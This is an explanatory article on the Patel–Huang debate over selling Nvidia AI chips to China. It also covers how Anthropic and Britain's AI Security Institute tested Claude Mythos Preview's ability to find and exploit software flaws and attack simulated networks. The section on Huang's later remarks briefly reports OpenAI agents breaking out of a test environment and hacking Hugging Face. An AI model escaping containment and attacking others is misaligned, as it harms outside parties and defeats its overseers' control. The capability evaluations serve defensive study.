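# Dwarkesh Patel and Jensen Huang on Nvidia's responsibility for chips that could train Mythos-class cyber models

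## The interview and the dispute over selling AI chips to China

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in designing AI chips. On 15 April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him, in which they argued for more than half an hour about whether Nvidia should sell those chips to China. AI models had become good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and Patel raised the danger that a Chinese company or the Chinese government might use American chips to build such a model or run a great many copies of one. Huang thought the danger was exaggerated and that keeping Nvidia out of China would do the United States more harm. Their dispute bears on the wider question of what a company selling such chips owes its own country when a foreign buyer could use them to build or run models capable of cyberattacks.

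Eight days earlier, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Patel based his first question about China on that announcement. In his published transcript, *Jensen Huang*, he asks whether Chinese developers would threaten American companies and national security if they had enough chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies of it.

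### The interview

Huang has run Nvidia for more than three decades and is the longest-serving chief executive in Silicon Valley, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026). In that time, Nvidia grew from a maker of graphics chips for games into the world's most valuable company. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned that day, and its board reinstated him on 23 November.

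Fortune (2025) described Huang as a longtime critic of American export controls who complained that they would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. He made much the same case in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), published in March 2026, a month before the Patel interview. Huang often describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He wants American companies to compete for each layer separately, and developers everywhere, including in China, to build on what he calls the American tech stack, meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them.

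Patel, who was 25, said at the outset that he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea, but that "I like to play devil's advocate against my guests". He had done the same to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supports export controls, by making him explain why America and China could not both have very powerful AI. The argument Patel put to Huang was therefore the best case for controls he could make on the day, rather than his considered position.

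The China segment runs from 57:36 to 1:35:06, a little over 37 minutes. Before it, Patel and Huang spend nearly an hour on Nvidia's business, discussing whether the company's grip on scarce components protects it from rivals, whether Google's own AI chips threaten it, and why it does not rent out computers itself. After they had gone over the same arguments about China several times, Patel offered to change the subject, but Huang said there was no need because he was enjoying it.

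Few interviewers had pressed Huang as Patel did. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts more than fifteen podcasts of at least an hour that Huang had appeared on since October 2022, and says almost none of them had really raised chips or China. In ChinaTalk's view, the one podcaster who did ask about chip exports, Stratechery's Ben Thompson, mostly told Huang how much he agreed with him. Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet that covers technology and politics, considered the exchange with Patel one of the best available summaries of two rival philosophies in American foreign policy.

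The transcript is good evidence of what each man was prepared to argue, but weaker evidence of the facts. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in whether Nvidia can sell chips to China. Patel was well prepared, but he is a generalist. When Huang told him earlier in the conversation that any shortage of chip-making capacity would clear within two or three years, Patel replied that other guests had told him the exact opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge between them. Both men also quoted figures from memory, and Patel said he did not have the numbers to hand when they discussed the speed of Chinese memory chips.

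### How chips become models

Nvidia's main product is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor designed for the arithmetic used in AI. AI models mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of these steps in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that joins many chips into one large computer, and it supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to control the chips. Huang told Stratechery that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which land, power supply and the building account for perhaps $15 billion to $17 billion. Most of the rest is spent on computing and networking equipment.

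Data centres now bring in nearly all of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, reports revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter that ended eleven days after the interview, including $75.2 billion from data centres. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing to China. When Huang argued for selling chips to China, Nvidia had largely lost that market and was doing very well without it.

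People in the industry call the processing capacity of such chips *compute* and often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers use it for two jobs.

The first job is training, which produces the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for using them to calculate an output from an input. The parameters start out random. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words, on thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that has to run. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model,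 train for longer, or try more ideas, which generally produces a more capable model.

Inference means running the finished model. Each answer takes computation, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips the operator has. For a model that can hack, training compute affects whether and when a country gets the model, and inference compute affects how many targets it can work on at once. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a seller can't easily allow one use and prevent the other.

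Much of the argument between Patel and Huang was about how far behind China's accelerators are. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Another firm then assembles the packaged chips into racks.

Manufacturers sort their processes into generations, or *process nodes*, with names such as 7nm and 3nm. The "nm" stands for nanometres, and the number once described a physical feature of the chip. It is mostly a label now, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area and usually gets more computation out of each watt. In April 2026 Nvidia was the biggest customer for TSMC's 3nm process and among the biggest for its 2nm process, while Patel described Chinese manufacturers, among them SMIC, as stuck at 7nm. (Huang did not accept that they would stay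 there.)

SMIC's main obstacle is that it cannot get machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, or *EUV*. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV uses light of very short wavelength, and TSMC relies on it for its most advanced nodes. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export rules keep them out of China. A manufacturer can still reach 7nm with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but the work is slower and spoils more chips.

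Memory matters almost as much as the processor. An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and a model's parameters are far too large to fit on the processor itself. High-bandwidth memory, or *HBM*, places stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. When Huang said that China had plenty of HBM2, an early generation of this memory, Patel answered that newer generations could be almost ten times faster, and that memory speed often limits both training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department rule in force at the time of the interview, set limits on both a chip's processing performance and its memory bandwidth.

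### Zero-days and exploits

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. Once the software's makers learn of such a flaw, they can write a fix, called a patch, and send it to users. A *zero-day* is a flaw the makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it and no patch exists.

An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw to crash the system or take it over. That means finding an input that triggers the flaw and then steering the program, step by step, until the attacker controls it. This used to take a skilled person days or months, which kept the number of good exploits low. A model that does this work quickly removes much of that limit.

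Defenders can use such a model too. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can patch it before anyone attacks, although the patch protects only the users who install it. The order in which countries acquire the model therefore matters, and much of what Patel said to Huang rested on the idea that American developers should have it first, with some time to fix flaws.

### Controls on equipment and controls on chips

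Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. The United States applies two kinds to AI hardware. Equipment controls restrict the sale of machines and tools that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. Chip controls restrict the sale of finished accelerators, such as Nvidia's. According to ChinaTalk, equipment controls affect how many chips China can make, while chip controls affect how many it can buy.

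Patel and Huang argued mainly about chip controls. In April 2026 Nvidia could apply for licences to sell China the H200, an accelerator from the generation before its current Blackwell line, and weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed those applications case by case but presumed it would deny applications for stronger chips. Nvidia had not yet sold the H200 to China under this policy. A week after the interview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing had not so far let Chinese companies buy it, according to Devdiscourse's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

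Equipment controls came up in the interview mostly as background, but the case for chip controls depends heavily on them. The importance of any one sale depends on its *marginal compute*, the capacity it adds to what the buyer already has or could get elsewhere. If Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, could supply as much computing power as Chinese developers wanted, an Nvidia sale would add little to China's capabilities, and refusing it would mostly cost Nvidia money. If Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, each shipment adds compute that the buyer would otherwise have gone without. Huang leaned towards the first view, and Patel leaned towards the second, largely on the grounds that China lacks EUV machines.

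For this reason, ChinaTalk saw the dispute over chip sales as something of a distraction. The newsletter complained that the Trump administration had made almost no progress on closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, even though Chinese chip and memory makers could not sustain their current output without foreign tools. It pointed to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the restrictions to all of China instead of to named companies, and would also cover the servicing of machines already installed in Chinese factories.

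That is probably right about the long run, but it is less clearly right about "these next few years", the period Patel was worried about. Huang estimated that new chip-making capacity takes two or three years to build, so tighter limits on most equipment would affect China's supply of compute only after a delay, though a ban on servicing might have an effect sooner. A finished accelerator can start work as soon as the buyer has a data centre ready for it, and Huang said that China had empty data centres with power already connected.

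## What Patel asked and what Huang answered

Patel's first question about China was whether a Chinese Mythos would threaten American companies and national security. Huang didn't answer yes or no. He replied that Mythos "was trained on fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China already had plenty of such capacity. He added that China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips, had half of the world's AI researchers, and had energy to spare. He then asked what, given all that, was the best way to create a safe world.

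Huang called China an adversary and said he wanted the United States to win, but he thought "victimizing" the Chinese and turning them into an enemy was probably not the best way to stay safe. He said American and Chinese researchers should instead be talking to each other, and the two countries should try to agree on what not to use AI for.

The hacking ability itself did not seem to bother Huang. He said that software is full of bugs and that AI is supposed to find them. He expected an industry of security start-ups to surround each powerful AI agent with thousands of others that would keep it safe. That industry would need open models, which anyone can download and modify, and many of those come from China. His answer was a reasonable account of how a defender might use such technology, but it did not address Patel's question about an attacker.

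### Who gets there first

Patel tried again, conceding that China could eventually train a Mythos-like model. But by some estimates, he said, it had a tenth of America's computing power. He thought this meant American developers would reach such abilities sooner, as Anthropic had, and could get software patched in the meantime. A country with less compute would also run fewer copies of a model, and he thought a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand. He asked whether it wasn't better for American companies to develop these abilities first.

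Huang agreed with that much, saying "We should always be first and we should always have more," but he denied that the rest followed. He said Patel's outcome would require China to have no compute at all, but that China had an enormous amount and had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about.

Even if China has enough compute to train such a model, more chips would let it run more copies, and an attacker with enough targets could use them all. Huang never addressed the number of copies. When Patel posted a short recap of the argument, the forecaster Peter Wildeford complained that Huang "dodges this entirely". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected that response and many others in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

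Huang did explain why he thought China had enough. AI work can run on many chips in parallel, so a country with cheap energy can make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C was a half to a third as good as Nvidia's H200, Huang replied that the Chinese used twice as many. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "A ton. Millions." The policy researcher Alec Stapp, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objected to this way of counting. Compute depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do, and China's 60% share of mainstream chips says little about that. (How much computing power China really had is a question for the evidence on Chinese chipmaking, and neither man settled it.)

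Patel later used the energy argument against Huang, saying that if China had so much power available, selling it more chips would give it more compute. Huang did not dispute this. He told Patel, "I just think you speak in absolutes," and said that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world. That lead is hard to reconcile with his claim that China was so well supplied that sales would make no difference, though both could be true, since a country with a hundredth of America's compute might still have enough to train one model.

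### Whose hardware the model runs on

Huang was more worried about which chips Chinese models would run on. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, released its models on Huawei's chips first. When Patel asked why, Huang replied that a model designed around Huawei's chips would put American chips at a disadvantage. He saw it as good news if a company developed a model that ran best on the American tech stack, and he thought Patel was presenting it as bad news.

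Patel doubted that a model tied its users to one kind of chip, since Anthropic already ran its models on three kinds. Huang answered, "I am the evidence," meaning that Nvidia's success showed how much better models ran on the hardware they were made for. He then conceded that switching was possible but took a lot of work.

Patel then asked Huang to suppose that Chinese companies got to the next Mythos first and found all the security holes in American software first, but did it on Nvidia hardware. He asked how that would be good.

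"It's not good," Huang said, twice, and then a third time: "It's not good. So let's not let it happen."

This was the closest Huang came to accepting Patel's concern. He agreed that the outcome would be bad even if it involved Nvidia's chips, so the choice of hardware could not be the only thing that mattered to him. Patel did not ask the obvious next question, which was how Huang proposed to prevent that outcome. He asked instead why Huang assumed that Huawei could replace every chip Nvidia didn't sell.

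Huang came closer to answering a minute or so later. Patel accepted that China might eventually out-manufacture everybody, but said the next few years were critical because models able to carry out these cyberattacks were arriving now. Huang said that made it all the more important for the world's models to be built on the American tech stack during those years. Patel asked how that would stop a more capable China from launching the attacks, and Huang replied that there was "no guarantee either way."

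Patel said that having the capability early would at least allow America to prepare. Huang did not address this point. He asked why Patel wanted one layer of the AI industry to lose an entire market for the benefit of another, and why he was "so fixated on that AI model" and "that one company", presumably Anthropic. He later repeated that giving up the Chinese market would be "all for the benefit of one company".

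The five-layer cake doesn't really fit Patel's question. The layers are all parts of the AI industry, and it is reasonable to ask whether a policy treats them fairly, but a hostile model would mostly hurt people outside that industry. A hospital or a power company has an interest in whether somebody can break into its computers, whichever layer earns more from the policy. Mowshowitz called the remark about one company bizarre, since the same reasoning would apply to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and Anthropic mostly does not use Nvidia's chips.

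When Patel asked how shipping chips to China would keep America ahead, Huang pointed to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which would be for the United States. He said American labs heard about new products first and got the first chance to buy them, and that Nvidia even invested in labs that didn't have enough money. He also asked whether Patel considered Nvidia an American company, and Patel said yes. This is a clear enough plan for keeping American hardware a generation ahead, but it leaves open how much an older generation would add to what China could do.

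### Enriched uranium

Patel recalled that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had likened the case for chip sales to Boeing boasting about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing had made the missile casings. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang said. Some news outlets used the remark in their headlines, including NDTV in *'Lunacy'*, which presented it as a reply to Amodei.

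Patel then compared compute to an ingredient of a weapon instead of a finished weapon, suggesting it was like enriched uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or go into a bomb, and he said the United States would not want to send it to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy", without giving a reason. Patel then asked how compute was not a weapon if it could run a model that used zero-day exploits against all American software.

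Huang said "the way to solve that problem" was, first, dialogue with China and with all countries so that people would not use the technology in that way. Second, he said the United States should have "mountains" of Nvidia's newest chips. He neither accepted nor rejected the word *weapon*, but he called what Patel had described a problem that needed solving.

Huang gave an argument against the analogy only later. He said that by Patel's logic, one might as well restrict microprocessors and DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. "You might as well say it to electricity," he said. The objection has some force, because a hacking model needs all of these things, and a rule against selling China anything such a model needs would forbid most trade in electronics. Patel answered that the United States did control the technology for making the most advanced DRAM. Huang said that American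 companies also sold China a lot of DRAM and ordinary processors, and that he thought this was right.

Both were correct about current practice, and together they had shown that being an ingredient doesn't settle the matter. It also depends on how much difference the ingredient makes and whether the buyer can get it elsewhere. Huang raised the second point when Patel brought up uranium for the last time. Patel said that America has more nuclear weapons than anyone and still doesn't want to send enriched uranium anywhere. Huang replied, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." Evidence can help settle whether Chinese factories can make the chips, but not whether a chip is like a bomb.

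Huang gave students at Stanford a different reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He told them that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. This argument weakens the comparison with a bomb but does little against the comparison with uranium, because Patel was talking about chips in the quantities needed to train a model or run it a million times over, which families don't own. One reader commented that a single graphics processor was more like a tiny fraction of a bomb factory.

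Another reader pointed out, awkwardly for Patel, that uranium comes in different grades and that countries have long exported nuclear technology for civilian use. Exporters sell low-enriched uranium abroad as reactor fuel, under inspection, while keeping weapons-grade material at home. So the analogy supports limits on quality and checks on the buyer better than it supports a ban on all sales. This is fairly close to the American rule at the time, which allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and presumed refusal for anything stronger.

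### "Loser premise" and "childish"

Neither of the two most quoted insults in the interview was an answer to the question of whether a Chinese Mythos would be dangerous.

The word "loser" came up in an argument about business. Huang had just said that giving up the Chinese market would make America lose the long-term race in chips. Patel pointed out that Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple excellent phones, but neither had locked in the market. Chinese companies, he said, now dominated both with their own products. Huang said Nvidia was different because of the developers who write software for its chips. Patel answered that American developers used Nvidia's chips too, but this had not stopped their companies from using other accelerators.

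Huang took this as a forecast that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market even if it could compete there. "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser," he said, and "that loser premise makes no sense to me." He argued that drivers can easily switch makes of car, but computing platforms are hard to leave. His examples were x86 and ARM, two processor design families that have lasted partly because so much software exists for them.

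Some of the coverage left out this context. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'* tied the line to selling chips to China in general, which is fair enough for a headline. *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, by the defence-technology investor Jack Barry (2026) in the national security outlet War on the Rocks, strays further from it. The article says Huang called Patel's premise a "loser premise" when asked about the downstream risks of advanced compute, but the phrase comes at a different point in the transcript.

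Shortly afterwards, Patel thanked Huang for going round in circles with him and started to say what he thought the crux was. Huang interrupted to say that the crux was Patel's habit of going to extremes. He said Patel believed that if America gave China any compute at all in this narrow moment, "we will lose everything", and added, "Those extremes, they're childish."

Patel had not taken the position that Huang called childish, and he replied that he did not think there was some key threshold of compute. He thought that "any marginal compute is helpful", since a developer with more of it can train a better model.

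Huang answered by asking Patel to acknowledge that any marginal sale by the American technology industry was beneficial. Patel refused, saying that if the chips were used to train models with offensive cyber capabilities, or to run more copies of them, a sale "enables a weapon of a kind", even if it wasn't a nuclear one. Each man wanted the other to accept the principle behind his own position. Patel later conceded that selling chips had a potential benefit, and asked only whether it outweighed the harm.

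### The question about cost

Patel next asked whether AI was different from other technology. If it could find zero-days, did America want to minimise China's ability to get there first and deploy it widely? Huang said that America wanted to be ahead, and added, "We can control that." Patel asked how America could control it if the chips were already in China and training the model. Huang said that America had tons of compute and researchers and was racing as fast as it could.

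Patel then challenged what looks like the weakest point in Huang's case. Huang had been saying that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, but also that China would do exactly the same things without Nvidia. Patel asked how both could be true.

Huang thought it was obvious: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." This is a consistent account of how customers behave, since a company may prefer one supplier and still manage with another. But it does not show that the company manages equally well. Patel made this objection, arguing that better chips meant more compute and more compute meant a better model. Huang at first denied this and said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. Then he stopped defending the point and said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He said America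 would gain from the sales because developers would work on American technology and their models would spread it around the world.

That was a large concession, and Huang made it in passing. For half an hour he had mostly argued that sales would not change what China could do. Now he acknowledged that they would add compute and argued that the benefit justified it. The second argument is logically stronger because it doesn't assume that a better chip makes no difference, but it does require someone to weigh the benefit against the harm.

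Patel tried to get Huang to acknowledge a potential downside of selling chips to China, leaving the benefit aside. He argued that compute is an input to powerful models, and that powerful models have offensive capabilities. He said it was good that American companies reached Mythos's level first and could protect their software. It would have been very bad, in his view, if China had got there earlier and deployed such a model widely, and one reason it hadn't was that America had more compute.

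Huang described what America could lose by not selling chips to China. He said America would give up the second-largest market in the world, and Chinese companies would grow there and build their own ecosystem. Their open models would spread that ecosystem abroad, he said, until it was superior to America's.

Huang's "also" could conceivably be read as an implicit yes, but he did not say so, and nothing later in the conversation clarifies it. Patel did not repeat the question. He responded to Huang's argument instead, saying he trusted Nvidia's engineers to adapt to whatever models China produced. The rest of the segment was about the market and the speed of chips. Near the end, Huang said that nobody was advocating "all or nothing", and that America should always have the best technology and the most of it, but should also compete everywhere else.

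Huang conceded more than his tone suggested. He accepted that America should be first and should have more compute, that a Chinese lead in hacking would be bad, and that Nvidia's sales would send China compute. He denied that China needed those sales to train such a model and that Nvidia was bound to lose the Chinese market. He did not say how much more dangerous a larger number of copies would be, or how much a few months of early warning would help the people patching software. Both are needed to estimate the harm Patel had asked about.

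Patel asked about threats, costs and consequences. The word "responsibility" does not occur in the transcript. It comes from Barry, who wrote that Patel had asked six different ways what responsibility the seller bears if a strategic adversary uses American compute to train models with such capabilities. Patel did not ask what Nvidia owed the United States, whether it would turn down a sale that the government permitted, or what it did to find out who its customers were. A chief executive could say yes to the question about cost and still hold that the government should decide what to do about it. It is therefore a little unfair to say that Huang refused to discuss his duties, since what he declined to concede was the factual point from which an argument about those duties would probably start.

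### How commentators judged the answers

Most of the written reaction went against Huang. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) wrote that Huang "evaded time and again" when asked about the potential threat, and that he refused to consider that better chips could improve China's offensive abilities. Huang did evade the question of cost, but the second criticism is a bit too strong, since he had said "It's not good" and "So what?"

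Kantrowitz also suggested that the interview went badly because Huang has to stay on good terms with the American government, China's leaders, his employees, the public and his shareholders, all of whom may be listening. In Kantrowitz's view, the best argument against export controls is that spreading Nvidia's technology makes AI models more likely to carry American values, but Huang could hardly say that outright without annoying Beijing. ChinaTalk thought Patel won on substance and that Huang stretched the truth most about China's chip-making capacity, but it also thought Huang was at a disadvantage because he had to avoid upsetting investors, China and President Trump.

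A listener on the Dwarkesh Podcast page asked more bluntly whether anyone expected Huang to suggest that the government ban his company from the world's second-biggest market. This is a fair defence of Huang, but it also means that his silence on the downside tells us little about what he privately believes.

Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, was much harsher. He concluded that Huang cared only about Nvidia's chip sales. He relied mainly on the remark about good news, which he took to mean that Huang would be pleased if China developed the best model, provided it ran best on Nvidia's hardware. The transcript doesn't support that reading. Huang was talking about DeepSeek and the American tech stack when he made the remark, and when Patel asked him shortly afterwards about nearly the same case, a Chinese Mythos running on Nvidia chips, he said it was not good. Mowshowitz's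 complaint that Huang moved between inconsistent arguments is better supported.

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) made the same complaint, asking why companies would pay so much for Nvidia's chips if they could do just as well by wiring together cheap, older ones. Huang had given part of an answer in the interview. American companies are short of electricity, so they will pay for chips that do more with each watt, while China has more electricity than it needs. But this does not explain why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips as well. Smith also noticed that Huang had praised China's researchers for inventing clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute", which is close to what Patel had been trying to get him to say.

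Even people somewhat sympathetic to Huang's economic argument disliked his answer about dialogue. In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) accepted the point about keeping a competitor reliant on American technology, but thought Huang was far too dismissive of the danger and called his appeal to cooperation between researchers the worst part of the interview. ChinaTalk and Mowshowitz both found the appeal naive. Whether such an agreement could work is a separate question that deserves fuller discussion than the few sentences Huang gave it.

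Huang also had defenders. Kantrowitz compared the interview to a Rorschach test, in which some people saw a brave defence of Nvidia against a needlessly hostile interviewer. The technology investor Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, suggested that one could predict people's reactions from whether they expected AI to match or exceed human abilities within a few years. One listener argued that Patel's view made sense only if the next few years were decisive, and that Huang was right if the contest would last for decades. Mowshowitz disagreed with Krishnan, arguing that Mythos already existed and nobody needed to believe in anything more powerful to see the problem.

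Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who favours rapid development, regretted Huang's performance for another reason. He had hoped for a better opponent of export controls because he thought it was usually bad for a field to have only one opinion. He wrote that young AI policy researchers find it almost impossible to be taken seriously unless they support the controls.

Nearly everyone thought Patel did well, but he made it easier for Huang to evade his questions. He tended to ask long questions containing several claims, so Huang could choose which one to answer. Another listener suggested asking Huang to confirm one short statement at a time, such as that selling chips would not speed up China's AI work. Patel also let the subject change after "let's not let it happen" and again after the question about cost. He never used Huang's earlier remark, "We have a shortage of GPUs." If Nvidia could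 not make enough chips for everyone, a chip sold to China might be one an American company had to do without. Mowshowitz thought this mattered a great deal.

### What Huang said later in the year

Huang discussed the danger of AI models again in September 2026, when he spoke to Ezra Klein of The New York Times. Much of that conversation was about OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang's advice to laboratories whose products were not ready was "Don't ship the product," as Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'*. If the laboratories really had no way of containing their experiments, he said, the answer was to shut them down. He added that companies shipping unsafe products faced civil and possibly criminal liability, and he supported using outside safety auditors.

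Here Huang assigned responsibility to the companies that develop the models. That works for an American laboratory, which people can sue and prosecutors can charge. It doesn't help much with the case Patel had raised, a Chinese government agency running a hacking model. American courts would largely be unable to reach the agency, and it would have no reason to regard a successful attack as a faulty product.

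Huang's view of China hardly changed. In a Bloomberg interview filmed in October and partly released on 9 November, he said again that anyone who cared about AI safety must open dialogues with China, and that the Chinese were competitors but "not our enemies", according to Carbonaro (2026), in *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*. But he sounded gloomier about the market. In April he had told Patel that leaving China was a policy mistake but that it was "not too late". In October he called it a mistake that was "hard to unwind" and said he had done his best to warn policymakers.

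## What Mythos Preview could do and what more copies of it add

Patel's worry depended on Mythos Preview being able to break into well-made software. When he interviewed Huang, most of the evidence for this came from Anthropic, the company that had built the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who worked for Anthropic, described its tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day the model was announced. They could give details of very few findings because more than 99% of the flaws did not yet have a patch. For some of the remaining findings, they published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a document. This lets anyone check later that Anthropic already had the document in April, but it doesn't show that the document's contents are correct.

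### How Anthropic tested the model

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. They started an agent, a copy of the model that could run commands as well as write text, and gave it a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Finally, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration.

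Many agents worked in parallel, and the researchers gave each a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined a few constants would score 1, and one that processed raw data from the internet might score 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files. A final agent then checked whether each bug report was "real and interesting", which removed genuine but minor flaws. Human experts reviewed the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

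Carlini and colleagues looked for new flaws because a model may reproduce the answer to an old one from its training data. They also concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm these almost perfectly, which makes the findings more trustworthy. Anthropic said the model also found many mistakes in programs' logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, but these are harder to verify because no such tool exists for them.

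### Flaws and exploits

The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program, although the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. Without help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws of this kind overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

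Mythos Preview's clearest improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

In the Firefox test described in its system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes to start from and ran five trials on each. The 181 exploits therefore came from 250 trials, a success rate of 72%. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it had started from, so the model was very good at recognising and using the best way in but had not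 found 181 different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still gained at least partial control in 85% of trials but full control in only 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the system card's charts.

Anthropic also ran a test that covered many more programs, using roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests important software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. It ran each model once on each of about 7,000 points where data enters these projects, and graded the worst crash on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets. That is about one run in 700, but repeating a run costs little, and the earlier models never took full control of a target.

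Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws depended partly on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports, a small part of the total. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the rest were similar, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. Six months later, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

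The model found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control nearly a dozen times by combining several flaws. Outside testers asked it to escape from a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and it found no new way out.

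### "The Last Ones"

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task involves finding and exploiting a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires using many in the right order.

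AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 computers in four separate zones. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

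Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Luck could explain some of that difference, since ten runs is a small sample. But the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version had never completed it.

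These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had nobody watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

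The lack of defenders seems the more serious limitation. An attacker can often get into a network with a stolen password, or perhaps with an exploit like those the model wrote in Anthropic's own tests. But a defender who notices the intrusion at step five can disconnect the machine.

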